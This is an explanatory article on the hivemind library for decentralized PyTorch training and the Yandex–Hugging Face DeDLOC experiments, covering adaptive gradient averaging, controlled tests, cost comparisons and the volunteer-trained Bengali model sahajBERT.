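# The hivemind library and the Yandex–Hugging Face collaborative training experiments

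## Training one model on many people's computers, and the hivemind library

The hivemind library is open-source software for training a single neural network on many computers connected only by the internet. It works with PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks, and is meant for groups that have no supercomputer but can gather machines from universities, companies and volunteers. In 2021, researchers at Yandex, a Russian technology company, and Hugging Face, which hosts a public collection of models and datasets, used it to train a Bengali language model, sahajBERT, with 40 volunteers. They named their training method DeDLOC, for Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations. Later that year they used the library to train a text-to-image model in public at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

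### Gradients, batches and averaging

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. To train it, a computer takes a batch of examples from the data, runs them through the network and measures the error. It then works backwards through the network to find the gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that says how to change the parameters to reduce the error. A piece of software called the optimizer applies the change. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, follows this rule:

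new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small positive number. Each such update is called an optimizer step, and a full training run takes thousands of steps or more.

The gradient of a batch is the average of the gradients of its examples, so several machines can share the work of computing it. If one computer processes *n*₁ examples and gets the average gradient *g*₁, and another processes *n*₂ examples and gets *g*₂, the gradient of the combined batch is (*n*₁*g*₁ + *n*₂*g*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂), the same as if one machine had processed all the examples. In data-parallel training, every peer (one computer taking part in the run) holds the whole model and processes different examples. The peers then average their gradients and all make the same update. The model therefore has to fit in each peer's memory, and at every step the peers have to exchange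 gradients with one number per parameter.

One way to compute the average is to use a parameter server, a central machine that collects all gradients and returns the result. With *n* peers and *P* parameters, the server receives *n* × *P* numbers per step and sends out as many. This is simple and tolerates unequal peers, but the server's network connection limits the speed of the whole system, as Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) note in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*, the paper that introduced DeDLOC.

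All-reduce avoids the central machine. Each peer collects a different part of the gradient from everyone else, averages it and sends the result back. A peer then sends slightly less than 2*P* numbers per step, whether the group has ten members or a thousand. This works very well in a cluster of identical servers, but when the machines are unequal, giving each an equal part makes everyone wait for the slowest connection. Some all-reduce systems let workers join and leave during a run, but Diskin and colleagues found that even in these systems a single participant with low bandwidth can slow training by orders of magnitude.

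### Why volunteers' machines are a hard place to train

Volunteer computing, in which people donate the idle time of their own devices to a scientific project, long predates these experiments. The best-known example is Folding@home, which simulates the physics of proteins. In April 2020, more than 700,000 volunteers gave it 2.43 exaFLOPs of computing power, or 2.43 billion billion operations per second, for research on COVID-19. Ryabinin and Gusev (2020), in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, explain why volunteer computing suits these simulations. Each Folding@home task simulates one protein for a set number of frames. A volunteer's machine can do this alone, contacting the server only to submit the result, and if the machine goes offline, the project loses only that task.

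Most machine-learning projects that used volunteers followed this pattern. MLC@Home participants train many small, unrelated models. Volunteers for the chess program Leela Chess Zero play games that serve as training data, while a central server trains the model.

Training one large model does not split up this way. Each optimizer step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so the peers have to keep exchanging gradients, and home connections are slow. Diskin and colleagues put ordinary desktop machines at 50 to 200 megabits per second and cheap cloud machines with GPUs at 10 to 50 gigabits. At 32 bits per number, the gradient of a model with 17 million parameters, the size of sahajBERT, is 68 megabytes and takes about five and a half seconds to send over a 100-megabit connection. The gradient of a model with a billion parameters takes more than five minutes over the same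 connection and 1.3 seconds over a 25-gigabit link.

Limited bandwidth is one of several problems. Ryabinin and Gusev also assumed delays of 20 to 250 milliseconds between home computers, consumer GPUs with 2 to 12 gigabytes of memory, and at least one failure a day on 5 to 20% of the machines. People also switch their computers off or need them for something else. A training method for volunteers must keep working through all of this, without the changing set of computers affecting the quality of the finished model.

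### From Learning@home to the 2021 collaboration

The library grew out of a paper by Max Ryabinin, of Yandex and HSE University in Moscow, and Anton Gusev, who had no institutional affiliation, and the system it proposed, Learning@home. They began by imagining a model a thousand times larger than GPT-3, then the largest conventional language model. Its parameters alone would take up 300 to 600 terabytes, so no volunteer could hold a copy, which ruled out data-parallel training.

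Their answer was to spread the model itself over the volunteers' machines, using a design called a mixture of experts. A layer of such a model consists of many small sub-networks, called experts, and a gating function that picks a few of them for each input. Only those few run, which keeps computation and traffic low. With millions of experts, though, the gating function cannot score each one separately, and no single machine can keep an up-to-date list of where they all are.

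Ryabinin and Gusev solved the scoring problem by placing the experts on a grid. An expert's score is the sum of one number for each of its coordinates. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, the gating function needs to produce only 2,000 numbers to rank a million experts. A peer finds the machines that hold the chosen experts by consulting a distributed hash table (DHT), a key-value store that the peers maintain together. If an expert doesn't respond in time, the peer leaves it out and rescales the weights of the others so they still add up to one.

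Learning@home also let peers work asynchronously, so a peer could start on new batches while it waited for results from old ones. This produces stale gradients, computed from parameters that other peers have since changed. Ryabinin and Gusev argued that staleness affects a mixture of experts less than an ordinary network, because two inputs will usually pass through different experts.

The tests supported the idea on a small scale. On four GPUs with artificial delays, Learning@home kept nearly its full speed at delays approaching 200 milliseconds, while ordinary model-parallel training, which passes each batch through a chain of machines, slowed down quickly. A language model with 256 experts trained successfully with an average delay of one second and a 10% chance that any expert would fail to respond. The failures improved its results, which Ryabinin and Gusev attributed to less overfitting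 on a small dataset. No volunteers took part in the tests, and Diskin and colleagues later wrote that the approach had only been tested in simulated conditions. However, Ryabinin and Gusev had also measured speed on three rented cloud machines in the western US, the eastern US and western Europe, and timed expert lookups with up to 10,000 DHT nodes in the same regions.

Students of the Yandex School of Data Analysis helped run the first truly collaborative experiments, according to Hivemind's *Acknowledgements*. By then the approach had changed to DeDLOC, which used data-parallel training again, with a complete copy of the model on every peer. This meant giving up the enormous models of the 2020 thought experiment in return for updates that match those of an ordinary cluster.

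In August 2021, insideHPC's *Yandex Finds Better Way to Train ML Models Over the Internet* presented DeDLOC as Yandex's solution, with Hugging Face and a University of Toronto professor as partners in training sahajBERT. The list of contributions in the DeDLOC paper supports crediting Yandex with the method and most of the code. Ryabinin designed and led the research, Michael Diskin worked out how to divide the averaging among unequal peers, and Alexey Bukhtiyarov wrote the core of the optimizer. All three were at Yandex.

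Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face came up with the idea of training with a community. His colleague Quentin Lhoest built the system that streams training data to the peers. Lucile Saulnier made the Bengali tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units for the model), and Albert Villanova del Moral tested the finished model on practical tasks. Yacine Jernite helped find the volunteers. Saulnier and Alexander Borzunov of Yandex designed the scheme that checks participants' identities. Gennady Pekhimenko, a professor in Toronto, supervised the systems design.

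### The parts of the library

The other parts rely on the DHT. A newcomer needs the address of only one peer already in the run to reach the rest. In a network of *N* computers, each keeps track of a number of others that grows only with the logarithm of *N*, and a lookup takes a similarly small number of requests. In a DeDLOC run, the DHT holds small items of information, such as how many examples the group has processed and which peers are ready to average, while the gradients travel directly between peers. At least one stable peer must be online at all times so that newcomers can join, but a cheap server without a GPU is enough.

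The library uses libp2p, a networking framework for peer-to-peer programs, to connect peers. Most home computers sit behind a router that performs network address translation (NAT), which lets several devices share one public address and blocks connections that start from outside. DeDLOC handles this in three ways. In hole punching, a third peer sends two others the information they need to reach each other, and both send data at about the same time, so that each router treats the incoming data as a reply. If that fails, a publicly reachable peer can relay the traffic. As a last resort, a peer runs in client mode, where it opens connections to others and sends its gradients but accepts no connections, so it cannot average anything for them.

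In decentralized averaging, peers find partners through the DHT, form a group and run all-reduce within it. DeDLOC adds a rule that gives each peer a share of the averaging suited to its connection. The library can also shrink what the peers send, either by storing each number in 8 bits or by using PowerSGD, which approximates a large table of gradient values as the product of two narrow ones. With a width of four, a 1,000 by 1,000 table is reduced from a million numbers to 8,000. The approximation gets worse as the two tables get narrower.

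The code for remote experts comes directly from Learning@home. It lets one machine host parts of a model while others send it inputs and receive outputs and gradients. DeDLOC does not need this, because each of its peers has the whole model. According to the release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of hivemind*, this code moved to libp2p only in version 1.1.0.

Most users deal mainly with the last part, `hivemind.Optimizer`, introduced in version 1.0.0. It wraps an ordinary PyTorch optimizer and handles the counting, the search for partners and the averaging.

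### One training step, from script to update

The example in Hivemind's *Quick Start* trains a small image classifier with two peers on the same machine. The script is normal PyTorch apart from two additions. It starts a DHT, which prints an address for other peers to use, and wraps the optimizer in `hivemind.Optimizer` with a name for the run, a batch size of 32 and a target batch size of 10,000. The target batch size is the total number of examples the peers must process before they combine their work.

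The script then loads 32 images, computes the error and calls `loss.backward()`, which produces the gradient. Next it calls `opt.step()`, which updates the model in plain PyTorch but here also adds 32 examples to the group's total. Two equally fast peers reach 10,000 examples after about 156 calls each. The optimizer then spends up to three seconds looking for partners and abandons the averaging if it has not succeeded within ten seconds.

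A setting controls what peers do between those rounds. The tutorial switches on local updates, so each peer changes its own copy of the model at every call and the group periodically averages the parameters. In DeDLOC, peers leave their parameters unchanged and add up gradients until the group reaches the target batch size. They then average the gradients in one round, and every peer makes the same optimizer step. Diskin and colleagues describe this as mathematically equivalent to training with large batches on a regular cluster. Large batches also help with slow connections because the peers communicate less often.

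A peer that joins late or misses a step downloads the current parameters and the optimizer's internal state from another peer before it contributes. No peer has a fixed quota, because the target is a total for the whole group. According to the website of Training Transformers Together, the NeurIPS run, when several fast machines join, the others process fewer examples per step and training speeds up, and when a machine fails and loses its work, the rest process slightly more to make up for it.

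### Licence, releases and upkeep

The project has been on GitHub since 2020 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use and change the code, including commercially. The developers build and test it mainly on Linux. GitPedia's *Hivemind*, a mirror of the GitHub page, dates version 1.1.12 to 3 January 2026. Signatures on PyPI's *hivemind* (2026), the library's page on the official Python package index, confirm this date. GitPedia still listed that version as the latest release in mid-June 2026.

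The previous version, 1.1.11, dates from 20 April 2025, according to Snyk's *hivemind* (2025). It mostly contained bug fixes and changes to keep up with newer versions of Python and PyTorch, while version 1.1.12 added builds for more platforms and minor restructuring. According to PT-Edge, a site that tracks software repositories, the code last changed on 11 January 2026 and had no commits in the 30 days before 11 April. The developers have not archived the project, and they still describe Hivemind in their documentation as in active development and advise users to "expect some adventures". But the release record looks more like upkeep of a finished design. Some of the later work has happened in projects that build on the library, including OpenDiLoCo and Node-0.

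## DeDLOC: how the work is divided, and the controlled tests

Diskin and colleagues fixed the number of examples that go into each DeDLOC update so that the quality of the finished model would stay steady as volunteers came and went. To keep slow connections from holding up the group, DeDLOC recalculates how much of the averaging each peer should do as the group changes.

### One update with a changing group

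Before the run, the organizers choose the target batch size, the learning rate and the other settings, and keep them the same regardless of how many peers take part. Peers add up gradients at their own pace until their combined batch reaches the target size, then average the gradients in one round and all make the same update.

Suppose the target is 4,096 examples and three peers process 20, 10 and 2 examples per second. They reach the target in 128 seconds, with the slowest peer supplying 256 examples. If the second peer disconnects after 64 seconds, the group loses the 640 examples that peer processed, and the other two need another 122 seconds to reach the target, so the update still uses 4,096 examples.

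Each peer also counts the updates it has made, so it can tell from the others' counts when it has missed a step and needs to download the current state.

### Choosing who averages what

In ordinary all-reduce, each of *n* peers averages 1/*n* of the gradient. DeDLOC lets the shares differ, and it can also tell a peer to leave its own gradient out. The aim is to make as many updates per second as possible with the machines available. Three kinds of measurement describe each peer *i*:

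- *s*ᵢ is the number of examples it can process per second, which is zero for a peer without a GPU.
- *d*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are its download and upload speeds.
- *t*ᵢⱼ is the highest speed at which it can send data to peer *j*, which may be lower than either peer's own limit if they are far apart.

*B* is the target batch size and *P* the number of model parameters, with network speeds in parameters per second. The plan has to settle three unknowns:

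- *c*ᵢ is 1 if peer *i* contributes a gradient and 0 if it does not.
- *a*ᵢⱼ is the speed at which peer *i* sends its gradient to peer *j* for averaging.
- *g*ⱼᵢ is the speed at which peer *j* returns averaged values to peer *i*.

The group computes gradients at a rate of Σᵢ *s*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / *B* batches per second. It averages them at the rate of the peer that receives the full result most slowly, minᵢ Σⱼ *g*ⱼᵢ / *P*. If computing and averaging run at the same time, the slower of the two sets the pace, so the problem is:

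maximize min( Σᵢ *s*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / *B* , minᵢ Σⱼ *g*ⱼᵢ / *P* )

The solution has to respect four limits:

- *g*ᵢⱼ ≤ *a*ₖᵢ for every peer *k* with *c*ₖ = 1. Peer *i* cannot return averages faster than the slowest contributor sends it gradients.
- Σⱼ (*a*ⱼᵢ + *g*ⱼᵢ) ≤ *d*ᵢ, summed over all other peers. Everything peer *i* receives has to fit its download speed.
- Σⱼ (*a*ᵢⱼ + *g*ᵢⱼ) ≤ *u*ᵢ, again over all other peers. Everything it sends has to fit its upload speed.
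- *a*ᵢⱼ + *g*ᵢⱼ ≤ *t*ᵢⱼ. The traffic between two peers has to fit the connection between them.

Diskin and colleagues turned this into a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly. The goal and limits of a linear program may contain only sums of the unknowns multiplied by constants. The minimum in the goal isn't allowed, so they replaced it with a new variable, ξ, required ξ to be no larger than the computing rate or any peer's averaging rate, and maximized ξ.

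The yes-or-no variable *c*ᵢ was the other obstacle. DeDLOC lets it take any value from 0 to 1 and rewrites the first limit as *g*ᵢⱼ ≤ *a*ₖᵢ + (1 − *c*ₖ)*d*ᵢ. This is the same as the old limit when *c*ₖ is 1, but when *c*ₖ is 0, peer *i* can work at up to its full download speed without waiting for peer *k*. In practice, a peer whose value is below 1 discards its gradient entirely, but the program still counts a fraction of that peer's computing speed, so the actual rate can fall short of the calculated one.

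Each peer solves the program itself instead of receiving a plan from a central machine. All peers use the same deterministic solver and settings, so they reach the same answer. Solving the program took less than 50 milliseconds and was done about twice a minute. Each peer then averages a share of the gradient proportional to the lowest speed at which it can return results to any other peer.

When the machines are equal and reliable, the best plan is ordinary all-reduce. If a peer with a very fast connection and little computing power joins them, it becomes a parameter server. Diskin and colleagues found that with real volunteers the best plan was usually a mixture.

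### A worked example

Take a gradient of 100 MB, three GPU peers that can send and receive 10 MB per second, and an auxiliary peer, with a CPU only, that can do 15 MB per second. The auxiliary peer has no gradient of its own and does not need the result. Ignoring latency, three possible plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Each GPU peer sends | CPU peer receives | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce among the GPU peers | 133.3 MB | nothing | 13.3 s |
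| CPU peer as parameter server | 100 MB | 300 MB | 20 s |
| 4/7 of the averaging to the CPU peer, 1/7 to each GPU peer | 114.3 MB | 171.4 MB | 11.4 s |

The all-reduce plan leaves the CPU peer's connection idle, while the server plan makes the GPU peers wait for the CPU peer to receive three full gradients.

The best split keeps every connection busy until the end. If each GPU peer averages a share *y*, it sends 100 × (1 − *y*) MB of its own gradient to the others and returns 100*y* MB of averaged values to each of the other two GPU peers. Sending this total of 100 × (1 + *y*) MB takes 10 × (1 + *y*) seconds. The CPU peer receives its share of the three GPU peers' gradients, 300 × (1 − 3*y*) MB, in 20 × (1 − 3*y*) seconds. The two times are equal when *y* is 1/7. Each peer sends as much as it receives.

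The better plan saves 1.9 seconds over all-reduce, but this speeds up training only if averaging is the bottleneck. If the GPUs need 30 seconds to process a batch and averaging runs in the background, all three plans give the same training speed. A real round also includes the time peers need to find each other. Hivemind's documentation recommends allowing 10 to 15 seconds for this over the internet, about as long as the averaging takes here.

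### Connections behind home routers

The plan works only if peers can reach each other through their home routers. In hole punching, a third peer sends two others each other's public addresses. This depends on routers that give a device the same public address and port for every destination.

Other routers use a different address for each destination, so no other peer can use the address that the third peer saw. Peers behind these routers need a relay. Diskin and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which almost two thirds of router vendors had devices that supported hole punching over TCP, the internet's standard protocol for reliable connections.

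In DeDLOC, publicly reachable peers help other peers connect to each other, whereas internet telephony and similar services usually run dedicated servers for this. The network needs at least four publicly reachable peers so that a new peer can determine its own public address.

The linear program assigns no averaging to peers in client mode. If many peers use this mode, the few that others can reach must do all the averaging, which is one reason to add auxiliary peers on cheap servers. According to Hivemind's documentation, each peer can safely set client mode or the auxiliary role for itself. The controlled tests did not measure how often connections from behind home routers succeeded.

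### Averaging in small groups

If all peers average together, one peer's failure can make the whole round fail. If each of 1,024 peers has a 0.5% chance of failing, a round with all of them succeeds less than 1% of the time. A group of 32 succeeds about 85% of the time, and a failure affects only that group.

DeDLOC took its averaging method from *Moshpit SGD* (Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2021). With nine peers on a three-by-three grid, the peers in each row average their values, then the peers in each column do the same. After these two rounds, all nine have the exact overall average. More generally, *M*ᵈ peers in groups of *M* need *d* rounds.

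A grid cannot be kept in order when peers come and go, so Ryabinin and colleagues replaced it with a rule that peers who have just worked together must join different groups in the next round. In all-reduce, each member of a group averages a different numbered part, and that number determines the member's next group. Peers find their new partners by looking up the number in the distributed hash table. If groups are incomplete or members fail, the result is approximate, but repeated rounds bring it closer to the true average.

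In simulations with 512 to 1,024 peers, ordinary all-reduce was fastest when nothing failed, but at a failure rate of 0.5% it needed too many retries to be practical. Ryabinin and colleagues also trained ALBERT-large, a language model with 18 million parameters, on up to 66 rented GPUs across three continents, using two rounds of averaging in groups of eight. Training was 1.5 times faster than on one server with eight V100s, a type of data-center GPU. The final loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, was the same for both within the margin of error. The rented GPUs had almost three times the server's raw computing power but cost less per hour.

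DeDLOC chooses the group size that should produce an overall average in the fewest rounds, counting retries. Diskin and colleagues wrote that with several hundred active volunteers, most rounds would include at least one peer with network trouble. But all their experiments had far fewer participants and very few serious network failures, and the best group size was always the whole collaboration. The DeDLOC results therefore give no evidence about small groups, and the support for using them comes from the *Moshpit SGD* experiments on rented machines.

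### Delayed updates and the claim of equivalence

Diskin and colleagues argue that DeDLOC is equivalent to ordinary large-batch training, assuming that all gradients in an update are computed from the current parameters. The batch may slightly exceed its target size, because peers process a few more examples between reaching the target and starting to average. The standard convergence guarantees still apply, because if one example's gradient has a variance of at most σ², the average over *m* or more examples has a variance of at most σ²/*m*. The examples also have to be a fair sample of the data, so each peer reads the pieces of the dataset in a different random order and shuffles the examples in a buffer of 10,000.

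But the same paper also adopts delayed parameter updates, which break the assumption. Peers start computing the next gradients while they are still averaging the last ones, so every gradient is one update out of date when they apply it:

new parameters = current parameters − learning rate × gradient at the previous parameters

This differs from the ordinary training rule, and the convergence argument does not cover it. The effect of the delay therefore has to be measured experimentally.

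The technique comes from *ZeRO-Offload* (2021), which describes a system that saves GPU memory by running the optimizer on the CPU. In that system, the delay lets the GPU keep working while the CPU updates the parameters. The system introduces the delay only after about 40 steps, because gradients change rapidly at the start of training. In a GPT-2 run of 100,000 steps, the delayed version fell slightly behind early on, caught up after 5,000 steps and then matched the original. A BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions reached a final score of 92.8 both with and without the delay.

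Nabli, Fournier and colleagues (2024) later reported less favorable results in *ACCO*. They trained a language model with 36 million parameters on short stories and found that the delay "greatly hurts convergence". Starting with 40 ordinary steps, as in *ZeRO-Offload*, did not solve the problem, and even 500 left a noticeable difference. Doubling the training time narrowed the gap but did not close it. These results show that one step of delay is not always harmless, although they were presenting a competing method, and their model, data and optimizer differed from those in the DeDLOC tests.

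The best direct evidence for DeDLOC is from the volunteer run, whose loss fell almost exactly as it did in an ordinary run with the same number of updates. Diskin and colleagues attribute the small difference to chance or to the slightly larger batches. They do not specify which of their experiments used delayed updates, so this comparison may not test them. Hivemind's documentation for an earlier optimizer, `CollaborativeOptimizer`, lists a setting for target batch size but none for delayed updates.

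Users can turn the delay on or off in `hivemind.Optimizer`. The hivemind guide from PyTorch Lightning, a framework built on PyTorch, warns that the delay slightly affects convergence. The claim that DeDLOC is equivalent to large-batch training is well supported when the delay is off, but when it is on, the match is approximate, and how close it is depends on the model and on how the run begins.

### The image test: SwAV

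The first controlled test used SwAV, a method for learning from images without labels. Diskin and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection with 32,768 images per update. They compared three setups:

- The server setup had eight machines, each with a V100 and a 1-gigabit connection.
- The workstation setup had 16 machines with older consumer GPUs (GTX 1080 Ti) and 200-megabit connections.
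- The hybrid setup combined all 24.

The hybrid setup trained fastest, beating the servers by 40% and the workstations by 52%. Its model reached 72.2% accuracy in image classification, which the researchers considered comparable to the original SwAV results. The slow workstations thus added useful computing power without harming the model. Since the hybrid setup also had the most machines, its lead does not show how much the division of averaging contributed.

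For that, Diskin and colleagues timed 100 averaging rounds with each method. The table gives the mean times in seconds:

| Machines | All-reduce | Parameter server | DeDLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 at 1 Gb/s | 1.19 | 4.73 | 1.20 |
| 16 at 0.2 Gb/s | 5.3 | 39.6 | 5.3 |
| All 24 of these | 5.69 | 14.1 | 2.96 |
| 16 at 0.2 Gb/s and 1 at 2.5 Gb/s | 5.3 | 3.22 | 3.18 |

With equal machines, DeDLOC took as long as all-reduce. With one fast machine added, it was about as fast as a parameter server. On the mixed hardware, it was 1.9 times faster than all-reduce, which was the faster of the two fixed methods. That figure is for the averaging round alone, and the gain in training speed depends on how long the GPUs take to compute a batch.

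### The language test: ALBERT

The second test measured training speed directly. Diskin and colleagues trained ALBERT-large on Wikipedia, using cloud machines with T4 GPUs, which are cheaper than V100s. ALBERT is sensitive to changes in batch size, so the test would reveal whether a method failed to keep the batch size constant. Several of ALBERT's layers also share the same parameters, so peers have less data to send.

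The baseline was 16 machines with 25-gigabit connections. Limiting the connections to between 50 and 200 megabits made training about 2.5 times slower. Adaptive averaging then raised the speed by about 47%. Adding four auxiliary peers on 1-gigabit connections increased the total gain over the slowed run to more than 60%, which brought training to roughly 64% of the baseline speed.

Finally, they added eight GPU peers with 100-megabit connections that alternated between eight hours of work and eight hours off. This brought the speed to 74% of the baseline without making training unstable. An average of 20 GPUs were working at a time, compared with the baseline's 16, so each achieved about 59% of what it would have with a fast connection. That may be worthwhile for volunteers' machines that would otherwise stand idle, but someone paying for each GPU would have to weigh the loss against the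 price of a better network.

### What training cost in 2021

Diskin and colleagues also compared the monthly cost of six setups with roughly equal training performance. Preemptible machines are cheaper because the cloud provider can take them back at any time.

| Setup | Machines | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud, guaranteed | 8 V100 GPUs | $16,898 |
| Cloud, guaranteed | 16 T4 GPUs | $5,299 |
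| Cloud, preemptible | 8 V100 GPUs | $5,133 |
| Cloud, preemptible | 16 T4 GPUs | $2,074 |
| Rented from individual owners | 16 consumer GPUs and 4 CPU servers | $5,148 |
| Volunteers | 4 CPU servers, with volunteers supplying the GPUs | $257 |

The organizers' bill falls from $16,898 to $257, a factor of about 66. Volunteers take on part of the cost; Diskin and colleagues expected each to pay $9 to $30 a month for electricity and internet access. For 16 volunteers, that adds $144 to $480, for a total of $401 to $737. This is still 23 to 42 times cheaper than the most expensive option, but only about three to five times cheaper than preemptible T4s. The estimate leaves out the purchase and wear of the volunteers' computers and the work of recruiting and helping volunteers.

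The $257 also depends on choosing a provider that does not charge for network traffic. Diskin and colleagues estimated that running the auxiliary peers at a major cloud company would cost $5,000 to $6,000 a month in traffic charges alone, about the price of renting 16 guaranteed T4s.

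## sahajBERT: a Bengali language model trained by volunteers

In the controlled tests, Diskin and colleagues decided which machines took part and when. In May 2021 they asked volunteers, who could join and leave as they pleased, to train a Bengali language model using DeDLOC. They chose Bengali because it has over 230 million native speakers but had few pretrained models. A pretrained model has already learned from a large amount of general text, so others can fine-tune it, or adapt it to a particular task, with far fewer labelled examples.

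### Finding volunteers and getting them started

Forty people took part, 30 of them Bengali speakers. Most of the volunteers came from Neuropark, an online community interested in collaborative training. According to the forum post that invited them, *Collaborative Training Experiment of an Albert Model for Bengali*, volunteers needed only an account with Google Colab, a service that runs Python notebooks on Google's machines and offers free GPUs. Anyone could run the training script, but the organizers also wanted native speakers to check the tokenizer and the tool that splits text into sentences.

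To join, a volunteer sent the organizers a Hugging Face username. Once the organizers had added it to a list of approved participants, the volunteer opened a ready-made notebook on Colab or Kaggle, a similar service, checked that it had a GPU, ran it and entered their Hugging Face login. Kaggle's sessions lasted longer than Colab's. Volunteers could use both services at once, but the organizers asked them not to run two GPU sessions on the same service. In the launch message, the organizers promised a version for home computers later.

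During the run, the organizers posted daily updates, and a live dashboard showed all volunteers how many examples they had processed. The organizers congratulated the top contributors on a final leaderboard. Diskin and colleagues found that this kept people engaged but gave no credit to auxiliary peers. They consider how best to recruit volunteers an open question.

### The model and its training text

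sahajBERT, which the participants named in a poll, has the ALBERT-large design and about 17 million parameters. The model card, Neuropark's *sahajBERT*, lists two training tasks. In one, the model fills in hidden words. In the other, it judges whether two passages are in their original order.

The hivemind README calls the model an ALBERT-xlarge, but the weights file in Neuropark's *sahajBERT* repository is only 72.4 MB. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 18 million parameters, far fewer than an ALBERT-xlarge has.

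Lucile Saulnier's tokenizer first merges different encodings of the same Bengali character and removes extra spaces. It then separates punctuation and digits from words and cuts the words into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000. To choose the pieces, it uses a unigram language model, which gives each one a probability and picks the most probable way to divide the text.

The training text came from two collections:

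| | Bengali Wikipedia | Bengali part of OSCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 657 MB | 6.2 GB |
| Documents | 167,786 | 1,114,481 |
| Files | 10 | 4 |

OSCAR is a multilingual collection of web text. The organizers gave each Wikipedia article double weight to make up for the difference in size and quality, so 23% of the examples came from Wikipedia and 77% from OSCAR.

Volunteers could start training without first downloading all this data. Each peer streamed documents from a storage service into its shuffling buffer and replaced used examples with new ones. Splitting and tokenizing the text on the volunteer's machine took very little time compared with running the model. Diskin and colleagues also proposed a system in which peers would store parts of the dataset and share them with each other, much like BitTorrent, but did not build it for these experiments.

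### Who supplied the computing power

The 40 participants used 91 devices, most of them only now and then. The median participant contributed about 1.5 days of GPU time, and a few gave more than 200 hours. Except at the start and end of the run, 15 to 35 devices were usually active at once, depending on the time of day. Activity fell in the last three days, probably because participants could see on the dashboard that the model had almost stopped improving.

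The hours on Neuropark's leaderboard add up to about 101 days. The top four contributors supplied 40% of that time and the top ten about 70%, while the bottom half supplied 7%. At least five usernames match author names on the DeDLOC paper, and those accounts supplied about 13% of the hours. A run like this depends heavily on a few committed people, some of whom may be its organizers.

The organizers also added 16 preemptible cloud machines, each with a T4 GPU. The count of 15 to 35 active devices probably includes these T4s, because the leaderboard hours average fewer than 13 devices at a time over eight days.

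An average volunteer device used 6.95 GB of network traffic an hour, or about 15 megabits per second. Diskin and colleagues compare this to high-quality video streaming. At that rate, the median contribution of 1.5 days would use about 250 GB, a lot for someone with a monthly data limit. But much of the volunteers' computing power came from free cloud services, so that traffic did not pass through their home connections. When the organizers planned a second run in September, they listed local GPUs among new things to try. So the first run is good evidence that DeDLOC can handle people joining and leaving, but weaker evidence that it works over home internet connections.

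### Training speed

The model converged in eight days, 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary run on eight V100 GPUs. The volunteers' run was faster because it made more updates per day; both runs improved at almost the same rate per update. A caption in BigDATAwire's *An All-Volunteer Deep Learning Army* (2021) incorrectly gives the two runs about the same training time, but the article's text has the correct figure.

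The 16 T4s account for a large part of that speed. In their cost comparison, Diskin and colleagues treated 16 T4s as roughly equal to eight V100s. By that measure, the organizers' own machines could have matched the baseline alone, and the volunteers added another 0.8 times the baseline speed, a little under half of the total. This estimate is rough because the T4s were preemptible.

### How good the model was

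Diskin and colleagues compared sahajBERT with three existing models. XLM-R Large covers 100 languages and has 560 million parameters, 33 times as many as sahajBERT. Its developers trained it on 500 data-center GPUs. IndicBERT is an ALBERT model for 12 languages, and bnRoBERTa was trained only on Bengali.

The first test was to find names of people, places and organizations in the WikiANN dataset. It was scored by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the names it finds. The second test was to sort articles from the Soham news dataset by category. For each model and task, the researchers tried ten combinations of learning rate and input length, chose the best on validation data and fine-tuned the model three times with different random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation in percent, and also includes the larger sahajBERT-XL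 from the second run.

| Model | Names (F1) | News categories (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| bnRoBERTa | 82.32 ± 0.67 | 80.94 ± 0.45 |
| IndicBERT | 92.52 ± 0.45 | 74.46 ± 1.91 |
| XLM-R Large | 96.48 ± 0.22 | 90.05 ± 0.38 |
| sahajBERT | 95.45 ± 0.53 | 91.97 ± 0.47 |
| sahajBERT-XL | 96.59 ± 0.26 | 92.91 ± 0.43 |

sahajBERT clearly beat IndicBERT and bnRoBERTa on both tasks. Against XLM-R Large, it was one point behind on names and two points ahead on news. Three seeds are enough to show that the large gaps did not come from luck in fine-tuning, but they say little about a difference of one point, and nothing about how much the result would change if volunteers trained the model again from scratch. Both tasks also consist of assigning labels, so they do not show how well sahajBERT answers questions or recognizes that one sentence follows from another.

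Later tests by other researchers gave mixed results. In *BanglishDepYT*, Roy, Sharif and Islam (2026) used sahajBERT to detect signs of depression in Bengali social media posts. On a set of 21,910 posts translated from English, it did best of four models, with a top F1 score of 0.910. BanglaBERT, a Bengali model whose developers had about four times as much training text, scored 0.885.

sahajBERT did less well on comments that Bengali speakers had written themselves on YouTube. On a test set of 126 comments, BanglaBERT came out ahead with four of five ways of cleaning the text. On another set of 150, sahajBERT averaged 0.781 over ten seeds, behind two multilingual models for Indian languages, MuRIL at 0.814 and IndicBERTv2 at 0.793. Neither gap was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

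YouTube comments are full of emoticons, stretched-out words and Bengali in Latin letters, which are probably rare in sahajBERT's training text. Roy and colleagues continued its pretraining on 163,217 unlabelled comments, which took 4.5 hours on one consumer GPU. The model's average score rose to 0.816, but a comparison of individual predictions showed no significant improvement. The pretraining comments also included the test comments, though without their labels. Still, the experiment shows an advantage of small open models, which other people can adapt with little computing power.

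Developers of Bengali models now have much more text to train on. In *Efficient Monolingual Pretraining in Low-Resource Settings Through Morphology-Aware Tokenization, Principled Corpus Denoising*, Hossain and Kabir (2026) trained models of 66 to 135 million parameters on 52 GB of Bengali text, more than seven times as much as sahajBERT had. They found that a tokenizer made for the language mattered most, which supports the decision to build one for sahajBERT.

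### The larger model, sahajBERT-XL

The organizers planned to start a second run on 2 September 2021. In the forum post *Collaborative Training Experiment Round 2 with Yandex and HuggingFace*, they asked for home computers with at least 6 GB of GPU memory and an upload speed of 30 megabits per second, and expected training to take about two weeks.

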